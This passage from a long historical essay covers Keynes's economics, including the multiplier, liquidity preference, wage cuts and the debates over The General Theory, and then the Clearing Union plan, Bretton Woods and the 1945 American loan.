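If *c* is 0.8, the multiplier is 5, and £1 million of public works raises total income by £5 million. The first recipients spend £800,000, the people who receive that spend £640,000, and so on. In the 1929 pamphlet Keynes had called such indirect effects very important but impossible to measure precisely. In a 1931 article Kahn worked out a formula for the effect on employment, and Keynes credited him with the idea.

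Keynes expected public works to create fewer jobs in practice than the multiplier implied. If the government hired 100,000 people and the multiplier was 4, he wrote, it would not be safe to count on 400,000 jobs. Borrowing for the works might raise interest rates, or the policy might frighten private investors. Some of the spending would go on imports, and re-employed workers would stop drawing relief that the government had paid for by borrowing. He thought the multiplier might be as low as 2 or 3 for a country like Britain.

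### Investment, interest and wage cuts

In Keynes's theory, employment depends on investment, and investment can be too low because it depends on uncertain expectations. A business invests when it expects a return above the rate of interest. But Keynes thought that people know very little about what a railway or a copper mine will earn in ten years, so investors assume that things will go on much as they are. Professional investors mostly try to guess how share prices will change. It makes no sense to pay 25 for a share whose long-term prospects justify 30 if the market will value it at 20 in three months. He compared this to a newspaper competition in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick. New projects also need what he called animal spirits, an urge to act that does not come from calculation, and investment can collapse when these fail.

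Earlier economists expected interest rates to fall and revive investment, because they thought interest balanced saving against investment. Keynes pointed out that someone who saves in banknotes earns no interest. He concluded that interest is the reward for giving up cash, and called the desire to hold money liquidity preference. People hold money for everyday payments, as a precaution, and to speculate on changes in interest rates. A bond that pays £4 a year for ever sells for £100 when interest is 4 per cent, but only £80 when it is 5 per cent. Anyone who expects the rate to rise will want to hold cash. In a crisis many people want cash, which keeps interest rates up just when businesses expect to earn less.

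Keynes disagreed with the many economists who thought lower wages would cure unemployment. He accepted that one firm could hire more people if only its own wages fell, because most of its customers earn their incomes elsewhere. But when all wages fall, customers' incomes fall too, and employers who hire more people will be disappointed by their sales unless spending has risen for some other reason.

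Keynes found some possible reasons why wage cuts might raise employment. Lower wages help exports if foreign wages do not fall as well. They also reduce the cash people need for everyday payments, which may lower interest rates, but a central bank can do the same by creating money, without years of industrial conflict. Falling wages and prices also make existing debts harder to repay. If people expect wages to fall by another 2 per cent next year, employers have a reason to wait, which has roughly the same effect as raising the interest rate by 2 percentage points. Patinkin notes that money wages fell by 7 per cent in Britain between 1925 and 1933 and by 28 per cent in the United States between 1929 and 1933, but real wages rose in both countries because prices fell further.

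### How the two kinds of unemployment differ

In *The General Theory* (1936), unemployment can occur without any change in technology if people want to save more than businesses want to invest. Keynes's remedy was more investment, which he increasingly expected the state to organise. In 1930 he had relied on time and, eventually, a shorter working week. Under the later theory, a labour-saving invention reduces total employment only if spending fails to keep up with what the economy can produce. It may even create jobs for a while if firms invest heavily in the new equipment.

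Keynes had also changed his mind about saving. In the essay, saving builds up capital, which brings abundance. In *The General Theory* he argued that a rich country is more exposed to unemployment, because its people save more at full employment and it has to find more investment to match. In one of his examples, a two-thirds fall in investment reduces employment by only 2 per cent in a poor community but by 19 per cent in a rich one. Growth alone would therefore not bring the leisure he had hoped for in 1930, because some of the free time might be unemployment.

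### When the theory took shape

Keynes lectured each year on whatever book he was writing, so *John Maynard Keynes Narrates the Great Depression* (2016) treats his lectures of 1932 to 1935 as annual drafts of *The General Theory*. In the autumn of 1932 he changed the course's title from the theory of money and prices to "A Monetary Theory of Production". *The Turning Point in Keynes's Theoretical Development* (Hirai, 2013) uses those lectures and the manuscript "The Parameters of a Monetary Economy" to date the turning point to late 1932. Patinkin dates it to 1933, relying mainly on students' dated notes because scholars disagree about the dates of some surviving drafts.

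Hirai and Patinkin are mostly dating different events. Hirai dates a new model and says explicitly that Keynes did not yet have the finished theory of employment. Patinkin dates Keynes's realisation that a fall in output could itself bring saving and investment back into balance, and 1933 seems the better date for that. Keynes told Harrod in 1936 that the idea about consumption had come first and liquidity preference "appreciably later". The proper definition of the expected return on investment came last, after "an immense amount of muddling and many drafts".

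### Probability and rigid wages

Keynes's investors of 1936 are clearly linked to the walker with the umbrella in *A Treatise on Probability*. He wrote in a footnote that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "improbable", and referred readers to that book's chapter on the weight of arguments. He also repeated that ignorance does not justify treating outcomes as equally likely. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) contrasted roulette, where the odds are known, with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper in twenty years, about which he wrote, "We simply do not know."

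That is good evidence that he still believed some probabilities have no number, whatever he had conceded to Ramsey. But in 1921 he was asking what the evidence makes it reasonable to believe, and by 1936 he was describing how people copy one another and trust the current price when the evidence is too thin to settle the matter. The 1921 book contains little about this behaviour, so *The General Theory* continues his earlier doubts about measurement more clearly than it continues his theory of logical relations.

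Keynes assumed fixed wages early in The General Theory, but called this a simplification and dropped it later. Many textbooks nonetheless say that his explanation of unemployment depends on wages not falling. Patinkin argues that if the theory had needed rigid wages, it would not have been new, since economists already knew that rigid wages could cause unemployment. Keynes did recommend keeping money wages fairly stable, because he thought falling wages would make a slump worse.

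Matías Vernengo recently criticized Skidelsky on this question. In *Robert Skidelsky and the Many Lives of Maynard Keynes*, written in April 2026, a week after Skidelsky's death, he praised Skidelsky for restoring Keynes the person but complained that he had accepted the view that the theory rests on market imperfections. Vernengo thinks Keynes broke fundamentally with orthodox economics. He is right that the theory does not need rigid wages, but he quotes no passage in which Skidelsky says that it does. The break was also incomplete, since Keynes wrote that once the state had secured enough investment for full employment, he had no objection to the classical account of how markets determine what is produced.

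### Objections and replies

The Canadian economist Jacob Viner doubted that hoarding mattered much, since most people invest their savings at the best rate they can get. Keynes replied in 1937 that the public as a whole cannot hoard more cash than exists. When more people want cash, the price of bonds falls until enough of them give up trying to hoard, so the harm comes from higher interest rates rather than larger hoards. Viner also criticised his definition of involuntary unemployment, and Keynes agreed that the book needed improving on that point.

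Keynes's Cambridge colleague Dennis Robertson thought liquidity preference was another way of describing the supply of and demand for loans. Keynes asked him to name one place where anyone had set out that older account. This was a good debating point but did not show that Robertson was wrong. Keynes accepted another of Robertson's arguments, that a recovery raises the demand for money and so pushes up interest rates.

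A. C. Pigou, the Cambridge professor whose work Keynes had attacked, made a stronger objection in 1943. He argued that if prices fall far enough, the money people already hold will buy so much that they will start spending again. In principle this refutes the claim that wage cuts cannot restore full employment. Patinkin, who did much to develop the point, thinks it would not have changed Keynes's practical conclusion, because prices would have to fall a long way, and the fall would ruin debtors and destroy confidence before spending recovered.

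The monetarists, led by Milton Friedman, argued that Keynes had paid too little attention to the quantity of money. Friedman and Anna Schwartz showed in 1963 that the American money stock fell by about a third between 1929 and 1933, and blamed the Federal Reserve for letting it happen. Peter Temin replied in 1976 that short-term interest rates had fallen after the 1929 crash, as they would if people were spending less and so needed less money. Friedman and Schwartz have the better case for the years of bank failures, and Temin for the first year of the slump.

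Friedman had also argued in 1957 that people base their spending on the income they expect over many years. If so, a temporary job on public works would raise consumption very little, and the multiplier would be small. Keynesians answer that unemployed people who cannot borrow will spend most of what they earn.

In 1968 Friedman attacked the use of demand policy to hold unemployment down permanently. Keynes had warned that extra investment beyond full employment would only raise prices, and he used the same reasoning in his 1940 plan to pay for the war. But Friedman argued that governments could easily misjudge where full employment lay, and that inflation would then keep accelerating as workers came to expect it and asked for higher wages. Inflation and unemployment rose together in the 1970s, which supported Friedman's argument, although the jump in oil prices was also a cause.

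## The Clearing Union plan, Bretton Woods and the American loan

Keynes returned to the Treasury in the summer of 1940, aged 57 and with a weak heart. He drew no salary and had no fixed duties. According to *Treasury Papers, Series Two, John Maynard Keynes*, the senior official Sir Richard Hopkins played a key part in bringing him in and was happy to let him work largely as he chose.

### How to Pay for the War

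A few months earlier Keynes had published *How to Pay for the War*, a pamphlet about the problem of too much spending. Extra spending in a slump puts idle people to work, but in a war nearly everyone already has work, and civilians can buy only what the armed forces leave. If war work adds £500 million to people's pay while the shops have nothing more to sell, and people try to spend the money, prices rise until the same goods cost £500 million more.

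Keynes proposed that the government hold back part of people's earnings as deferred pay. They would own the money but could not spend it until after the war, when he expected a slump that their spending would help ease. His plan exempted the lowest incomes and added family allowances. The government took up only a small version of deferred pay, but the 1941 budget used his method of estimating how far spending would exceed the goods available at current prices, and raised taxes to close most of the gap.

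Skidelsky treats the pamphlet as *The General Theory* applied to excess demand. In *Skidelsky's Keynes*, the economist David Laidler objects that the pamphlet's main idea was older, noting that Keynes himself wrote that economists had got clear about it in the previous twenty-five years. Laidler also quotes Moggridge's view that this was the "most sophisticated and successful" of Keynes's campaigns as a publicist.

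### The problem of surplus countries

Between the wars, a country on the gold standard lost gold if it bought more abroad than it sold. To stop the loss, it had to restrict credit and put up with unemployment, as Britain did after 1925. A country with a surplus could simply store the gold it received.

The Treasury circulated Keynes's first draft of a remedy in September 1941. The Bank of England's *Bretton Woods*, an internal history written in 1949, summarises the accompanying memorandum. In Keynes's example, a country that makes up a fifth of the world economy loses gold to economies that together are four times its size, so the loss puts about four times as much pressure on the country as the gain puts on everyone else. Cutting wages and prices also causes more hardship than raising them, and only the deficit country has to act. If it cuts its export prices, foreigners may not buy enough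 extra goods to make up for the lower price.

Keynes explained the plan to the House of Lords in May 1943, in a speech recorded in Hansard's *International Clearing Union*. He extended the argument about effective demand to trade between countries, saying that a country that keeps earning money abroad without spending or investing it can cause unemployment elsewhere.

### How the Clearing Union would have worked

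The British government published the plan in April 1943. Each country's central bank would have an account with the Clearing Union in bancor, a unit with a set value in gold. An importer would pay his bank in his own currency, and the exporter would be paid in hers. The Union would then subtract the sum from the account of the importer's central bank and add it to that of the exporter's. Central banks could buy bancor with gold but could not demand gold for bancor. Since bancor could only move between accounts, the Union could never run out of it.

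The Union would start with no money of its own. A country in deficit would run an overdraft, up to a limit called its quota. *Features of the Plans* (Riddle, 1943), a comparison for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the suggested formula as 75 per cent of the country's average yearly exports plus imports over three pre-war years.

Suppose two countries each had exports and imports totalling $800 million a year, giving each a quota of $600 million. If the first then imports $150 million more than it exports over a year, and the second has the matching surplus, the first will owe the Union $150 million and the second will have a credit of the same amount. Neither pays a charge, because charges begin only above a quarter of the quota.

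If the deficit continues, the debt and the credit reach $400 million in the third year. A country pays 1 per cent a year on the part of its average balance above a quarter of its quota, and another 1 per cent on the part above half. If the balances stayed at $400 million for a full year, each country would pay 1 per cent of $250 million plus 1 per cent of $100 million, which is $3.5 million.

Meanwhile the deficit country would face other rules:

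- It may not add more than a quarter of its quota to its debt in one year without permission.
- If its debt has averaged more than a quarter of its quota for two years, it may devalue by up to 5 per cent, once. Any other change in its exchange rate needs the governing board's consent.
- Before letting the debt pass half the quota, the board may require a devaluation, controls on money leaving the country, or the surrender of some of its gold.
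- If the debt stays above three-quarters of the quota for a year, the board may tell the country to reduce it, and after two more years may declare it in default.

A surplus country whose credit had averaged more than half its quota for a year would have to discuss remedies with the board. These might include expanding demand at home, raising the value of its currency, cutting tariffs or lending abroad, but the country would keep the final decision.

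The plan was less even-handed than its matching charges suggest, because only debtors could be forced to act, and a charge of less than 1 per cent of the balance would hardly make a rich country change its policy. Keynes admitted to the Lords that the approach to creditors might seem too tentative. The overdraft mattered much more than the charges, because it gave a deficit country several years to adjust without losing gold, and the surplus country supplied the credit by leaving its balance unspent.

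Some of the first objections came from officials at the Bank of England, who worried that people would take the Union for a cure-all. They also feared that if India and the Dominions kept their reserves in bancor, they would loosen their ties to London. Keynes redrafted the passage on the sterling area, the group of countries that banked in London, but did not fully satisfy the officials.

### White's plan and the American refusal

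Harry Dexter White, the chief economist at the American Treasury, had been working on his own plan. Members of his Stabilization Fund would pay in gold, currencies and securities to start it. A country short of dollars could then buy them from the Fund with its own currency, within limits. The plan also included a unit of account, the unitas, worth ten dollars, but it had only a minor role.

Riddle calculated that the quotas in Keynes's plan would total about $30 billion if every country except the wartime enemies joined. The minimum for White's fund was $5 billion. The two totals are not quite comparable, because Keynes's quotas were limits on overdrafts, while members would pay money into White's fund. The United States would have about 14 per cent of Keynes's quotas. If every other country borrowed to its limit and spent the money in America, the United States would have supplied nearly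 $26 billion of goods in return for bancor. Under White's plan it would owe only its subscription, which Riddle put at perhaps $2 billion, unless it agreed to lend more.

Riddle thought the $26 billion would never be reached, but that half was possible after some years. He also pointed out that countries could start borrowing without meeting any test, and that the overdrafts looked far too large for short-term needs. Votes depended on quotas, so the United States, the main lender, would have 14 per cent of the votes and the British Empire 35 per cent. Riddle found it hard to imagine the United States agreeing to pay a charge on money other countries owed it.

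Keynes had an answer to the complaint about open-ended lending. In the draft of August 1942, which the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, Diplomatic Papers, 1942* reprints, he compared a surplus country to a bank depositor, who loses nothing when the bank lends out an idle balance and can spend it at any time. This is a good answer when there are goods to buy, but after the war most countries would want American goods and have few of their own to sell, so the United States might have held its bancor for years. Keynes saw part of the difficulty and warned in the same draft that the plan's expansionist tendency could be dangerous while goods were scarce.

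### What survived at Bretton Woods

British and American experts settled most of the dispute before the conference, in a joint statement of April 1944 that followed White's design. Keynes defended it in the Lords on 23 May. He regretted losing the "elegance, clarity and logic" of the Clearing Union but called the new plan a considerable improvement, in some respects, on both of the plans it drew on (Hansard, 1944).

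According to the World Bank's history of the conference, 730 delegates from 44 nations met at the Mount Washington Hotel in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, from 1 to 22 July 1944. White chaired the commission on the International Monetary Fund. Keynes chaired the one on the International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, the core of today's World Bank. This work kept him busy with the institution he had done less to plan. The Spectator (1944) reported that the Fund's quotas were finally fixed at a total of $8.8 billion.

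| | Clearing Union, 1943 | White's fund, 1943 | IMF, 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total quotas | about $30 billion | at least $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Source of credit | overdrafts | subscriptions | subscriptions |
| Most the United States had to supply | nearly $26 billion | its quota, perhaps $2 billion | its quota, $2.75 billion |
| New currency unit | bancor | unitas | none |
| Pressure on surplus countries | charges and consultation | a report, and rationing of their currency | scarce-currency clause |

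Bancor, the overdrafts and the charge on credit balances all disappeared, but several of Keynes's aims survived in weaker form. Countries could draw on the Fund in a temporary emergency instead of cutting imports, and could control capital movements. A country could change its exchange rate to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", and the Fund could not object because of the country's domestic policies. This met Keynes's demand that Britain should never again have to create unemployment to defend the pound.

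The scarce-currency clause dealt with surplus countries. If demand for dollars threatened to exhaust the Fund's supply, the Fund could declare the dollar scarce, and members could then limit what they spent on American goods. The clause served Keynes's purpose, but the idea was American. White's 1943 draft already provided for sharing out a scarce currency, and Keynes told the Lords that the Americans had offered the protection "of their own free will". He did not expect anyone to use the clause, because he thought a creditor would always lend first.

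The Fund has never declared a currency scarce. Europe was desperately short of dollars after the war, but the clause depended on the Fund's own holdings, and the Fund lent so little that it did not run out of dollars. The United States eventually supplied them through the Marshall Plan of 1948, so Keynes was right about what a creditor would do, though it is hard to attribute the aid to the clause.

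### The American loan and Savannah

To fight the war, Britain had sold many of its foreign investments, cut its exports and borrowed heavily from India, Egypt and others. It depended on Lend-Lease, the programme under which the United States supplied its allies without asking for cash. In *Our Overseas Financial Prospects*, a memorandum of 13 August 1945, Keynes (1945) estimated that Britain would still need about $5 billion from the United States even if exports recovered fairly well. Lend-Lease ended within weeks, after Japan surrendered.

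Keynes led the delegation that went to Washington in September. He believed Britain had made the greater sacrifice and that the Americans owed it compensation. In his August memorandum he warned that the Americans would want to call any help a credit. But Laidler, following Skidelsky, describes how he convinced himself and the government that a just settlement would come. The negotiators instead discussed what Britain could afford to repay. The agreement of 6 December provided $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, repayable over 50 years from 1951 at about $119 million a year. A further $650 million settled what Britain owed for Lend-Lease supplies.

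The hardest condition was that, a year after the loan took effect, Britain had to let foreigners change the pounds they earned from current trade into dollars. Keynes wanted this eventually, and had told the Lords in 1944 that London would lose its international position without it. But he had listed Britain's right to keep wartime controls for as long as the transition lasted as the first advantage of the Bretton Woods plan. Britain gave up much of that right in the loan agreement.

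Keynes defended the loan agreement in the Lords on 18 December. *What's the Context?* (2020), a British government history, quotes him as saying that Americans had never accepted "any literal principle of equal sacrifice", and asking whether the British had. The Lords approved the loan by 90 votes to 8, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Loan Measures*. Rejecting it would have meant deeper import cuts for a country already rationing food.

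Sterling became convertible on 15 July 1947. Foreigners rushed to exchange pounds for dollars, and on 20 August the government suspended convertibility, with most of the loan gone. The timetable had been far too short. Keynes, who died before convertibility began, had accepted it because he could not get the money otherwise.

In March 1946 Keynes went to Savannah, Georgia, for the first meeting of the governors of the Fund and the Bank. He wanted the Fund in New York, away from Congress and the embassies, and run by part-time directors. The Americans insisted on Washington and on well-paid, full-time directors, and they had the votes. He fell ill on the train back to Washington and died of a heart attack on 21 April, a few weeks after returning to England.

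### The label "architect" and Skidelsky's third volume

White has a better claim than Keynes to be called the architect of Bretton Woods, at least for the Fund, though people often give Keynes the title. Boughton (2024), in *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White*, writes that the conference adopted "essentially the White plan". James Boughton, who was the IMF's official historian, has given more than one explanation for this. In an article published by the IMF (1998), he attributed the outcome to American power rather than to White's superior intellect. In a later paper, *Why White, Not Keynes?*, Boughton (2002) added that White was more multilateral than Keynes and cared more about monetary discipline.

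The point about discipline fits the two plans well. The other point is less convincing for 1943, when Keynes told the Lords that his main object was to let money earned in one country be spent in any other. It fits his earlier views better, since early in the war he had admired, for its economics only, the trading system that the German banker Hjalmar Schacht had planned for a Nazi-controlled Europe. Keynes could fairly be called a "co-designer" of the Fund because he pressed for larger reserves and for obligations on creditors, but the institution that opened in 1946 was mainly White's.

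In *Fighting for Britain*, Skidelsky presents these years as a second war, in which Keynes defended Britain against an ally that meant to reduce its power. The Los Angeles Times' *Saving Capitalism From Itself* quotes one of Keynes's outbursts from the book: "America must not be allowed to pick out the eyes of the British Empire." The American edition is titled *Fighting for Freedom*, a change The New York Review of Books thought would be striking to British readers.

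British and American interests conflicted. INET's *Harry Dexter White and the History of Bretton Woods* describes how Britain wanted to keep the sterling area and lower tariffs within the Empire, while the Roosevelt administration wanted to open those markets to American exporters. The convertibility condition directly served the American aim. Laidler thinks Skidelsky makes White too hostile to Britain and too readily links that hostility to his alleged Soviet sympathies. An American official pursuing American interests would have taken much the same positions.

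The American economist J. Bradford DeLong (2001), in *Hoisted from the Archives*, found Skidelsky's book good but not the great one he had expected. In *Review of Skidelsky's John Maynard Keynes* (2002), he praised the narrative and the portraits but argued that Skidelsky had exaggerated the distance between Keynes and White. The evidence from 1943 supports DeLong. The Spectator (1943) judged the resemblances between the plans "enormously greater than their differences", and British officials in Washington were telling reporters much the same. The officials had a diplomatic reason to say so, but both plans did aim at stable exchange rates, credit for countries in deficit and an end to discriminatory currency controls. Skidelsky's account of a struggle fits the 1945 loan better than the design of the Fund.

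Moggridge had covered the same years in his 1992 account of Keynes's professional career. Laidler finds Moggridge's portrait of Keynes less vivid than Skidelsky's, but thinks Moggridge often explains the economics more clearly and accurately.
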